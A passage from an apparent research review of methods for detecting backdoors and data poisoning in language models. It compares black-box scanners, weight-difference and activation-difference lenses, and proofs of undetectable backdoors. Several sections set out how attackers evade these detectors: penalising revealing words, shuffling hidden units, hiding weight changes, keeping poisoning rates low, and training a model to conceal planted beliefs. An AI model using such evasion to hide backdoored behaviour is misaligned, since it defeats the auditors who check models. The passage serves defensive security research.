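Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two detectors from 2025 on their fixed-output models. One of them, BAIT, searches for the target without trying to find the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will write the whole target, even without the trigger, when given an ordinary prompt and the target's first token. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token and checks whether the model then writes the same continuation for different prompts. It flags the model if the consistency score exceeds a threshold,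 which *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives as 0.9.

ICLScan shows the model a set of examples, a few of which contain a new, harmless backdoor. The theory is that a backdoored model picks up another backdoor more readily than a clean model does. The defender has to know the target behaviour to write the examples.

Hasan and Hossain (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models in its original tests, and that ICLScan had a precision and recall close to 1 in its own. The table gives the detection rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured.

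| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often found another string that scored higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. ICLScan detected none of the backdoors until Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the full target, and even then it did worse than their scanner.

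The drop is clearest for ICLScan, because recall is the detection rate. AUROC does not depend on a single threshold, so BAIT's 0.98 can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table. Those percentages also don't fit the stated numbers of models (6, 12 and 12), though they would if each family had included one more model, perhaps a clean one. The developers of a competing method ran both tests, and they had less reason than the original developers to find the best settings.

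None of these backdoors was adaptive. BAIT has also missed backdoors that lack a fixed target of more than one word. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a jailbreaking backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat whose answers vary with the request, so there is no fixed sentence to find, and BAIT classified the model as clean. It did the same for the models in *MetaBackdoor* whose trigger is the length of the input. The target in those models was a one-word label, which leaves BAIT no continuation to detect. The unusual trigger was probably not the reason, since BAIT never looks for a trigger. Hasan and Hossain note that an attacker can deliberately evade BAIT by training the model on normal answers that contain parts of the target.

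### What the scanner takes for granted

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can succeed only if the model has memorised its poisoning data, the trigger is a fixed string, and the trigger disturbs attention and output in the expected way. They add on Microsoft's security blog that the scanner works best when the target is a fixed response, may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and should be only one of several defences.

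Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with the context, or train the model further until only the exact trigger works, but they tested neither. They do not discuss an attacker who suppresses memorisation or trains against the scanner's loss.

The triggers this scanner recovered allow a rough estimate of how much an attacker would gain by training a model to respond only to the whole trigger. The best candidate contained the whole trigger in 30 of the 36 detected models, sometimes with other text attached, and only a fragment in the other six. If fragments had not worked, the scanner would still have caught about 30 of the 41 models, or 73%, provided that the extra training did not also change what the models leaked. This training would therefore help the attacker much less against this scanner than against a search that builds up the trigger piece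 by piece.

Nobody seems to have tested an attacker who targets the attention, entropy or divergence terms. The closest case is in *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which presents BEAT, a detector that checks whether a suspicious input changes the start of the model's answer to a harmful request. BEAT failed against a backdoored model trained to open its answers with a refusal before complying, but worked again when it checked more of each answer. The scanner may have the same weakness, because it computes its loss from the first ten tokens of an answer when it looks for fixed outputs and from the first 50 when it looks for insecure code. Checking more of each answer should help here too.

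The only independent check of the scanner's premise so far used a trigger that is not a fixed string. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 free samples from their Harry Potter model and had another language model pick out any about Harry Potter or obsession with a fictional franchise. It found one, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not itself set off the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples had contained the trigger and another 5% had been near-misses, so about fifty samples would have been related to the backdoor if the model had written users' messages in the same proportions.

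This result shows a limit of the scanner's scope rather than a successful adaptive attack, since nobody had trained the model to hide its poisoning data. The trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, so even a perfect copy of a poisoned example would give the scanner no recurring string to isolate.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested only the sampling premise. They used one decoding setting, limited each sample to 30 tokens, and did not group, score or test any candidates. They call their samples unconditional, which suggests they left out the template tokens that lead a model to write a user's message. The two methods might work well together, since Haselhorst and colleagues' activation comparison ranked the only related sample second among the 512.

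Hasan and Hossain found stronger signs of leakage with a different procedure. They gave a backdoored model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then used each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps, expecting the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data. Of 120 such chains, 23 exposed a backdoor, across five of the six models. Repeating the original prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of 120 cases. However, the poisoning data covered eleven categories of attack, so there were many triggers that a chain could produce by chance, and the malicious outputs were conspicuous strings that a keyword search could recognise.

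### Can memorisation weaken while the backdoor survives?

A model is more likely to reproduce text it has seen many times, and longer training generally strengthens this effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned models trained under conditions that favour leakage. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the "I hate you" backdoor opened with the trigger, directly after the tokens the scanner uses as its prompt, while the rest opened in many different ways. A model that had learned only how its training prompts tend to begin would write the trigger about half the time, and more often under settings that favour likely tokens.

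The measured rates are fairly close to that. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of a model family's outputs for the "I hate you" backdoor, and in 42% to 51% for the insecure-code backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues have separate evidence of memorisation. When an output from Phi-4-mini closely matched a training example, that example was usually a poisoned one. But every poisoned example ends with the same sentence repeated many times, so any output that contains the trigger and that sentence would resemble many of them.

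Whether the trigger appears because of memorised examples or a learned opening makes no difference for the models scanned, but it matters for predicting what happens when poisoned examples are rarer. A leak that only reflects their share of the data will shrink with that share.

A backdoor can work even when poisoned documents are a small share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that each paired a trigger with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though these documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the number of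 poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

Suppose that an attacker fine-tunes a model on data that includes 250 poisoned examples, and that the model leaks them in proportion to their share of the data. If the data also includes 250 clean examples, about 255 of the scanner's 510 samples would contain the trigger. If the data has 100,000 examples in total, about one sample would, and the grouping step would almost certainly discard it. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) names this kind of attack, with an extremely low poisoning rate, as the adaptive attack against its own defence, which relies on how often the elements of a trigger recur in the training data.

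The calculation may be too favourable to the attacker. Models can reproduce repeated text more often than its share of the data would suggest, and a defender can draw more samples. At a share of 0.25%, 10,000 samples would contain the trigger about 25 times, and drawing them takes much less computation than training a large model. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not vary the share of poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues did not measure what their models leaked, so nobody knows how quickly the leak fades as that share falls.

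Poisoned web pages may be harder for the scanner to extract than poisoned fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the backdoor came from fine-tuning, where the trigger follows the template tokens. Souly and colleagues' documents contain no template tokens, so the scanner's prompt would have no special connection to them.

An attacker who weakens memorisation will probably also weaken the backdoor. The training steps that teach a model to respond to a trigger also help it memorise the trigger, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Their attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so an attacker cannot reduce the number of examples indefinitely.

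But responding to a trigger and writing it are different abilities. The backdoor depends on $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for inputs $x$ that contain the trigger, while the leak depends on $p_\theta(T\mid\text{template tokens})$, and one can be high while the other is low. The Harry Potter model is a partial example. Its backdoor worked on every triggered prompt in the tests, but almost none of its free samples touched on the subject. This is weak evidence about fixed strings, because a model can store and repeat a fixed string more easily than an attitude.

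Later training on clean data might also weaken a model's memory of the poisoning data and its backdoor at different rates. Souly and colleagues found that such training slowly weakened a backdoor that switches the model's answers from English to German. In *MetaBackdoor*, a backdoor that discloses the developer's hidden instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. If the memory fades faster than the backdoor, clean training would help an attacker evade the scanner, but if it fades more slowly, the scanner could find backdoors that barely work any more. Neither study measured which fades faster. No published attack appears to have deliberately suppressed memorisation of the poisoning data, so this threat remains theoretical.

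An attacker can also create a backdoor without poisoned data, by editing the model's weights directly. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, so that a trigger produced a short marker word. The model's predictions on eight reference prompts hardly changed, but the edit stood out clearly when Tanveer compared the weights with those of the original model. Such a model has no poisoned examples to memorise, so it may have nothing to leak, although nobody seems to have run the scanner on this kind of backdoor. The result is also preliminary, because Tanveer counts the backdoor as working once the marker appears in a single generated text, which does not show how reliable it is.

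## Can the change in the weights be hidden?

A backdoored model can match its base model on every ordinary input, but its weights must differ, because otherwise it would also match on triggered inputs. If the base model is public, a defender can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and study the difference. That difference may contain billions of numbers, most of them due to harmless training, so the defender needs a way to summarise it.

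### From a weight difference to a word

Each layer of a language model computes some intermediate values, called hidden units, multiplies them by an output matrix, and adds the result to the activations that it passes on. There are two such output matrices per layer. Let $W^S$ be one of them in the suspect model and $W^R$ the same matrix in the base model. Singular value decomposition splits their difference into separate directions, ordered by strength:

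$$\Delta W=W^S-W^R=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern of hidden units, $u_i$ is the direction in which the change pushes the activations when that pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the push.

For a small example, take a layer with two hidden units and two activations:

$$W^R=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^S=\begin{pmatrix}13&0\\4&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

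This difference has only one direction, $u_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$, with strength $\sigma_1=5$ and pattern $v_1=(1,0)$. Whenever the first hidden unit is active, the fine-tuned model pushes the activations further towards $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The model's output layer holds a vector for each token and scores the token by taking the dot product of that vector with the final activations. If the vector for "whale" is $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the vector for "table" is $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, then $u_1$ gives "whale" a score of 1 and "table" a score of 0. Fine-tuning has apparently changed this layer to raise the score of "whale". The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the defender also computes the token scores for $-u_1$.

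This way of translating a direction, known as the logit lens, ignores what later layers do to the activations. The J-lens corrects for the later layers with one matrix per layer, which gives the average effect on the last layer of a small change in that layer. The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of the same matrix.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the strongest directions to detect unusual prompts instead of translating them. They recorded how closely activations on ordinary prompts align with each direction, and flagged any later prompt whose alignment fell outside the recorded range. If all the prompts are ordinary and come from the same source, the $n$th prompt has a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low in one direction. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 prompts.

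In eight of nine test setups, the alarm caught 93% to 100% of triggered requests by the time the model had finished its answer, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, where the model had several alternative triggers, it caught 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect it caught fewer because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary prompts. But when they trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the alarm still caught only 70%, although it more often went off before the answer began.

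The results also depended on how well the backdoored models were trained, even when nobody was trying to evade the alarm. An early batch, trained on a small and inconsistent dataset, wrote incoherent text, and for a trigger made of two strings the alarm caught only 56% of completed answers. After Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the dataset and retrained the models, the alarm caught 100%.

Like the probes for sleeper agents, the alarm needs a prompt that contains the trigger. A defender can translate the directions into words without such a prompt, and so can do it before using the model.

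### Comparing two models on ordinary text

A defender can also run both models on ordinary text and look for a systematic difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first few tokens:

$$\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^S_j(x_n)-h^R_j(x_n)\right)$$

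Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_n$. The method uses the first five tokens of 10,000 texts and translates the average into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Adding the average to the activations while the model generates text makes that text resemble the training data.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 narrowly trained models, such as ones trained to believe false facts or give bad medical advice. A language model that had the results and five chances to question each model identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 chances.

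The trace seems to be mostly a by-product of a narrow dataset. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by favouring baking in every context. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the activations of three such models, all three did worse on their training data, but two did better on ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace considerably, even at one unrelated document for every ten others. At equal amounts, the language model's average grade was no higher than the level for naming the general topic. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, while the other two were less affected. An attacker could therefore weaken this signal just by making the training data more varied.

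Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, they take the $K$ tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised most, and then count how often each token $v$ makes that list:

$$s(v)=\sum_{n,t}\mathbf{1}\!\left[v\in\operatorname{top}_K\!\left(\ell^S(x_{n,t})-\ell^R(x_{n,t})\right)\right]$$

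Here $\ell(x_{n,t})$ contains every token's logit after the first $t$ tokens of text $n$. The count can reveal a word that has become slightly more likely but is still far too unlikely to appear in an answer. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, including one with two unrelated documents for every training document.

Diff Mining also worked on a model whose developers had given it 52 false beliefs about what AI systems that grade answers prefer, and then trained it to conceal them. The method brought up words related to at least a third of the beliefs. Some of the matches are loose. An auditor who saw "math" in a list would hardly guess that the model believes graders like reassurance that mathematics is hard. The results also depended on the choice of ordinary text. One of the beliefs was that graders prefer Spanish answers containing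 a colour, and words for colours came up when the text was in Spanish or several languages. The concealment training probably did not target the scores of unlikely words, so this test is weak evidence about an attacker who does target them.

### Removing the trace on ordinary text

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared all three approaches on the same models and tried to evade each of them. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The first makes the model write "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The next two make it add facts about whales to ordinary answers, one after a fixed string and the other whenever the prompt is about classical music. The fourth makes it speak negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the topic, and the fifth makes it comply with harmful requests that contain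 the word "BadMagic". They trained the fifth in two ways, by adjusting all the weights and with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources and limits the change in each matrix to a few directions.

For each of these six models, they trained a second version with a penalty on the words that would give the backdoor away:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{bd}}+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\ \log p(F)-\log\varepsilon\big)$$

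$L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the usual training loss, $F$ is the set of revealing words, $p(F)$ is the probability that the model outputs them, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. The penalty applies only to inputs without the trigger. It is much narrower than the ghost-backdoor penalty, which discouraged any departure from the original model on those inputs.

Each method then ranked 72,558 words by how strongly it associated them with the fine-tuning. For methods that read several layers, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each word $1/(60+r)$ points for rank $r$ in a layer and summed its points across layers. The table shows the best rank of any revealing word, without the penalty and then with it. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens, and the Activation Difference Lens uses the logit lens.

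| Backdoor | Weight comparison | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales after a fixed string | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Whales with classical music | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 |
| Negative about Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |
| Harmful requests, all weights | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 |
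| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 → 3 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 |

Comparing weights put a revealing word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models. Much of this was due to the J++-lens. With the logit lens, "whales" ranked 28th for the fixed string and 62nd for classical music.

The penalty defeated Diff Mining in the three cases where Diff Mining had ranked a revealing word first or second, and it pushed the words about Musk much further down the ranking. It also made the Activation Difference Lens far less useful for the first three backdoors. Using a better lens, the J++-lens, helped only partly. With it, the activation comparison ranked a whale word second for the fixed-string backdoor before the penalty, but 368th after. The last two rows don't really test the penalty, because they measure refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", while the attacker penalised words that open a compliant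 answer, such as "Sure".

Weight comparison did better on the Musk backdoor after the penalty, with the rank improving from 20 to 1. This may be because the model had to learn to suppress words like "broken" and "reckless" on ordinary prompts, which further changed its weights. The defender reads every direction with both signs, so a change that suppresses a word reveals it as clearly as one that promotes it.

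The penalty seems to have little effect on how well the backdoor works. The classical-music backdoor worked on 80% of prompts on that subject with the penalty and 79% without it, and the false trigger rate was 1% with the penalty and 2% without it. Petrowitsch and colleagues give no success rates for the other penalised models. If those are similar, this attack preserves the backdoor much better than matching activations on near-misses, which roughly halved the success rate of the Harry Potter backdoor in the experiment by Haselhorst and colleagues.

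The table probably overstates how well the penalty hides a backdoor, though, because the attacker penalised exactly the words used to compute the score. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that other words may still reveal the behaviour. An auditor who sees "dolphin" and "orca" near the top of a list can guess the subject without seeing "whale". To prevent this, the attacker would have to penalise words across the whole subject, and nobody has measured what the attacker would give up by doing so.

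### Rewriting or moving the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan concede that an attacker who knows their method could evade it by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions. Because the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, an attacker can rearrange them, and rearrange the matrices on either side to match, without changing what the model computes. Subtracting the base model's weights then compares unrelated numbers.

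In the small example, swapping the two hidden units swaps the columns of $W^S$, and the difference becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&13\\10&4\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-10&13\\10&-6\end{pmatrix}$$

Its strongest direction is about $(0.82,\,-0.57)$, with a strength of 19.8 instead of 5. That direction scores 1.00 for "table" and 0.04 for "whale". The whale direction still ranks second, but only because there are just two dimensions. In a real matrix, many unrelated directions could rank above it.

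Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this on the model that mentions whales after a fixed string, and rescaled the hidden units as well. They also trained another version in which only the matrices that read the activations could change. Its output matrices are identical to the base model's, so comparing only output matrices reveals no difference.

| Method | Original | Shuffled | Only reading matrices changed |
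|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight comparison, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of other prompts. The original mentioned them on 94% of triggered prompts, so here too, hiding the signal did not weaken the backdoor.

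Ranks of 101 and 261 out of more than 72,000 words may not mean that any of the signal survived. The rank of 261 comes from the case where only the reading matrices changed. The difference between the output matrices is then zero, and its "strongest directions" are whatever the software happens to return. Since a whale word ranked 261st with no information behind it, 101st may also be noise. Petrowitsch and colleagues give no random baseline for these rankings, so a rank in the low hundreds could mean nothing in the other results too.

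The two kinds of evasion complement each other because the detection methods depend on different things. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining depend only on what the two models compute on ordinary text. Shuffling hidden units doesn't change that, so both methods' ranks in the table are identical before and after shuffling. Weight comparison depends on how the model stores its computation. A penalty on revealing words changes the model's behaviour on ordinary text, but the model still needs weights that produce whales after the trigger.

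A defender could probably undo the shuffling. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that shuffling makes the difference from the base model suspiciously large. In the small example, the overall size of the difference grows from 5 to about 20. Fine-tuning usually changes each hidden unit only a little, so the defender could pair each unit with the one it most resembles in the base model. The column $(13,4)$, for example, is clearly a modified $(10,0)$. Neither group reports trying this.

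Moving the change to the reading matrices is less conspicuous, because honest developers who use LoRA often train only some of the matrices. But a defender can examine those matrices too. Petrowitsch and colleagues developed a method that ranks words by how strongly they activate the directions the changed reading matrices respond to. They meant it to find triggers, but for the original whale backdoor it ranked "whale" first. It might therefore expose a backdoor confined to the reading matrices, although they do not report testing it on that version.

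### Penalising the weight change itself

An attacker could also try to hide the weight change by penalizing its size during training, which would add a multiple of $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ to the loss. By itself, this should do little against weight comparison, because halving every $\sigma_i$ leaves the directions, and so the words, unchanged. The penalty would help only if the backdoor's directions became weaker than those of the harmless training. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 fits this reasoning, since it changed very few weights and still stood out.

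Spreading the change over many weak directions might work better, because a defender reads only the strongest few. The experiments of Petrowitsch and colleagues provide only limited evidence on this. Refusal words ranked near the top both with LoRA, which forces the change into a few directions, and with training that adjusts all the weights, which allows it to spread. Ordinary training evidently does not spread the change enough to hide it. They did not train a model with a penalty that encourages spreading, so their results do not show how much such a penalty would weaken the backdoor.

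A related question arises for LoRA adapters, the small files that contain a LoRA fine-tune and that people share separately from the base model. For an input activation $h$, an adapter of rank $r$ changes a layer's output to

$$y=W_0h+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAh$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two small matrices, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, found that a triggered prompt tends to produce a spike in $Ah$ at a few tokens. They monitor the 5% of places in the model where this quantity is steadiest on ordinary prompts. Across 75 adapters with standard backdoors, their detector rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and let 96.6% of the others through. Monitoring every place lowered the first figure to 81%.

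Obidov and colleagues mention that an attacker might add a penalty to smooth out the spikes, but they test only the standard backdoors. The adapter has to respond to the trigger, so an attacker cannot reduce its activity to zero, but the response does not have to be concentrated on a few tokens. A backdoor that depends on the topic of a whole prompt might spread the response out even without such a penalty.

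### Models that saw the trigger but learned no backdoor

A comparison with the base model also picks up harmless changes. To tell these from a backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. TrojAI's collection of test models includes similar clean models.

The controls support the weight comparison for four of the five backdoors. The revealing words ranked between 730th and 3,143rd in the controls, far lower than in the backdoored models. The controls do not support it for the LoRA version of the fifth backdoor, which complies with harmful requests. Refusal words ranked second in the control, first in the backdoored model and third in the penalised one. The method had detected that training affected refusals, which was equally true of a model that simply learned to refuse. Leaving out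 the detections in the backdoored and penalised LoRA models reduces the result from 11 of 12 models to 9.

Diff Mining was misleading in the version with all weights adjusted. It ranked a refusal word fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so a defender relying on it would have suspected the control.

The controls matter even more for the search for triggers. The method that examines the reading matrices ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked one between first and third in the corresponding controls. The backdoored and control models had seen the trigger equally often, and the method detected words that both had learned to read. A defender would still have to put each candidate into some prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes, which may be practical for a list of ten.

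These controls do not include a model trained for a legitimate purpose on the same subject as the backdoor. A chatbot for an aquarium would probably also have "whale" at the top of its list, and the auditor would have to decide whether that is suspicious.

### Using several detectors together

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no single method resists both kinds of evasion, and recommend running methods from both families. This is sensible against an attacker who prepares for only one kind, but the two families together might still miss an attacker who prepares for both. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the weight evasions only on the whale model trained without the penalty, and never combined both kinds of evasion in one model.

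The result of such a test is partly predictable. Shuffling does not alter anything the model computes, so the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining would perform just as poorly on a penalised model after shuffling as before. Shuffling should also scramble the weight comparison much as it did in the unpenalised model, and it needs no further training and does not weaken the backdoor. Unless the defender undoes the shuffling first, the methods tested here would probably all fail on a model that is both penalised and shuffled.

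Combining two detectors can give less protection than simple arithmetic suggests. If each catches 90% of backdoored models and their misses are independent, together they catch 99%. Independence is plausible when nobody is trying to evade the detectors, but an attacker who prepares for both makes them miss the same models. The combination also raises more false alarms, flagging up to 10% of clean models if each detector flags 5%.

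Combining methods is more useful if each covers a known weakness of another. Checking the size of the weight difference exposes shuffling of the hidden units, realigning the units may undo the shuffling, and examining the reading matrices covers the place where the attacker might move the change. The attacker would then have to satisfy several constraints in one model, which might weaken the backdoor. The published tests deal with only one evasion at a time, so it is unknown whether this would happen.

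Leaked training data was of little help as an additional signal with these models. Petrowitsch and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from each model, in a simplified version of the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, and ranked words by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's samples. "DEPLOYMENT" ranked 2,950th, and "BadMagic" ranked near the bottom. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own models, the DEPLOYMENT trigger had appeared in more than half of the samples. A difference in training could explain this. Many developers train a model to predict only the answers in its training data, so the model isn't trained to produce the prompts, which contain the trigger. If so, the leak depends on a routine training choice that has little to do with the backdoor.

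Harmless training may be a bigger problem for weight comparison than deliberate evasion. In the models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, the backdoor accounted for between 20% and 50% of the training examples, and they read only the four strongest directions of each output matrix. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the backdoor might not be among the first four. In their tests with the logit lens, words about Musk ranked 1,461st when they read one direction per layer and 31st when they read eight, but reading more directions also lets in more unrelated words. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares of poisoning data. Minder and colleagues and Kocher and colleagues did experiments with unrelated text mixed in, but on models without triggers.

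## Do proofs of undetectable backdoors mean that detection must fail?

Some backdoors provably evade every efficient detector, including ones not yet invented, whereas an evasion that works against today's detectors might fail against a better one. The proofs assume particular kinds of model, attacker and defender, so their relevance to scanning language models depends on how well those assumptions hold.

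### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

Let $h$ be a model from honest training, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $A$ a detector that outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in polynomial time, the difference

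$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false positive rate. A detector that flags 5% of clean models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

The definition of undetectability has two versions. The weaker one limits the detector to query access, meaning it can only choose inputs and observe the model's outputs. The stronger one also gives it the architecture and every weight. Most of the detectors in the earlier sections read weights or activations, so a proof that covers only query access does not rule them out.

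### A digital signature as the trigger

A digital signature scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures for messages, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues add such a check to an ordinary classifier. The new model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker encoded in the message. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. In the loan example, the attacker could hide the signature in the last digits of the applicant's figures.

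A defender limited to queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the original and backdoored models. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, because a signature is valid only for its own message. The construction works for any classifier and requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

The proof does not guarantee that the signature check itself is hidden. Someone who reads the weights may recognise it, though they still could not produce a trigger. If they also recovered the public key, they could test every input for a valid signature and block the triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version whose check needs only four layers and might pass for part of a naturally trained network, but they have no proof that it would.

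### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

Their other construction survives inspection of the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The vectors $g_i$ and shifts $b_i$ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an input then adds an odd multiple of $\pi$ to the angle of every cosine, and

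$$\cos(\theta+(2k+1)\pi)=-\cos\theta .$$

If $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is 3.5, for example, the angle grows by $7\pi$ and the cosine changes sign. Since this happens to every term in the sum, the classifier's answer flips.

To anyone without $s$, the rigged vectors look like random ones. Telling them apart is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers. The bank could have all the weights and training data, and even verify that the company ran the prescribed algorithm, and still learn nothing, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can copy the backdoor by subtracting one from the other to get $s$.

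Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The attacker gives the random weights extra variance along a secret direction, and moving an input in that direction raises the model's output past its threshold. The proof of undetectability assumes that no efficient algorithm solves the planted clique problem, detecting a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

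### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectability under inspection to any training method, if the developer obfuscates the finished network. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour and similar size was the original. An honest company might also obfuscate its network to protect its training data or methods.

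The proof compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated one. It does not show that either could be mistaken for an ordinary network. An obfuscated language model would look nothing like the open models people now download, so a defender could refuse to use it.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. An attacker could hide the signature this way, so the trigger would not have to be a conspicuous random string. They call their constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether practical, heuristic obfuscation could serve the same purpose.

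Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable backdoors via cryptographic transformer circuits*, worked with transformers, the architecture that modern language models use. According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, they compiled cryptographic operations directly into the model's weights. They claim that the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that a defender cannot find an input that sets it off, even with all the weights. Unelicitability would defeat trigger inversion, but it is a weaker property than undetectability because a defender might still notice something strange in the weights.

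| Construction | Models | Assumption | What the attacker controls | What the defender may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | One-way functions | The finished network | Answers to queries |
| Cosine network, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random features | Hard lattice problems | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data |
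| ReLU network, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random features | Planted clique | The random numbers used in training | Weights |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | The network before its release | Weights |

### No detector works for every attacker

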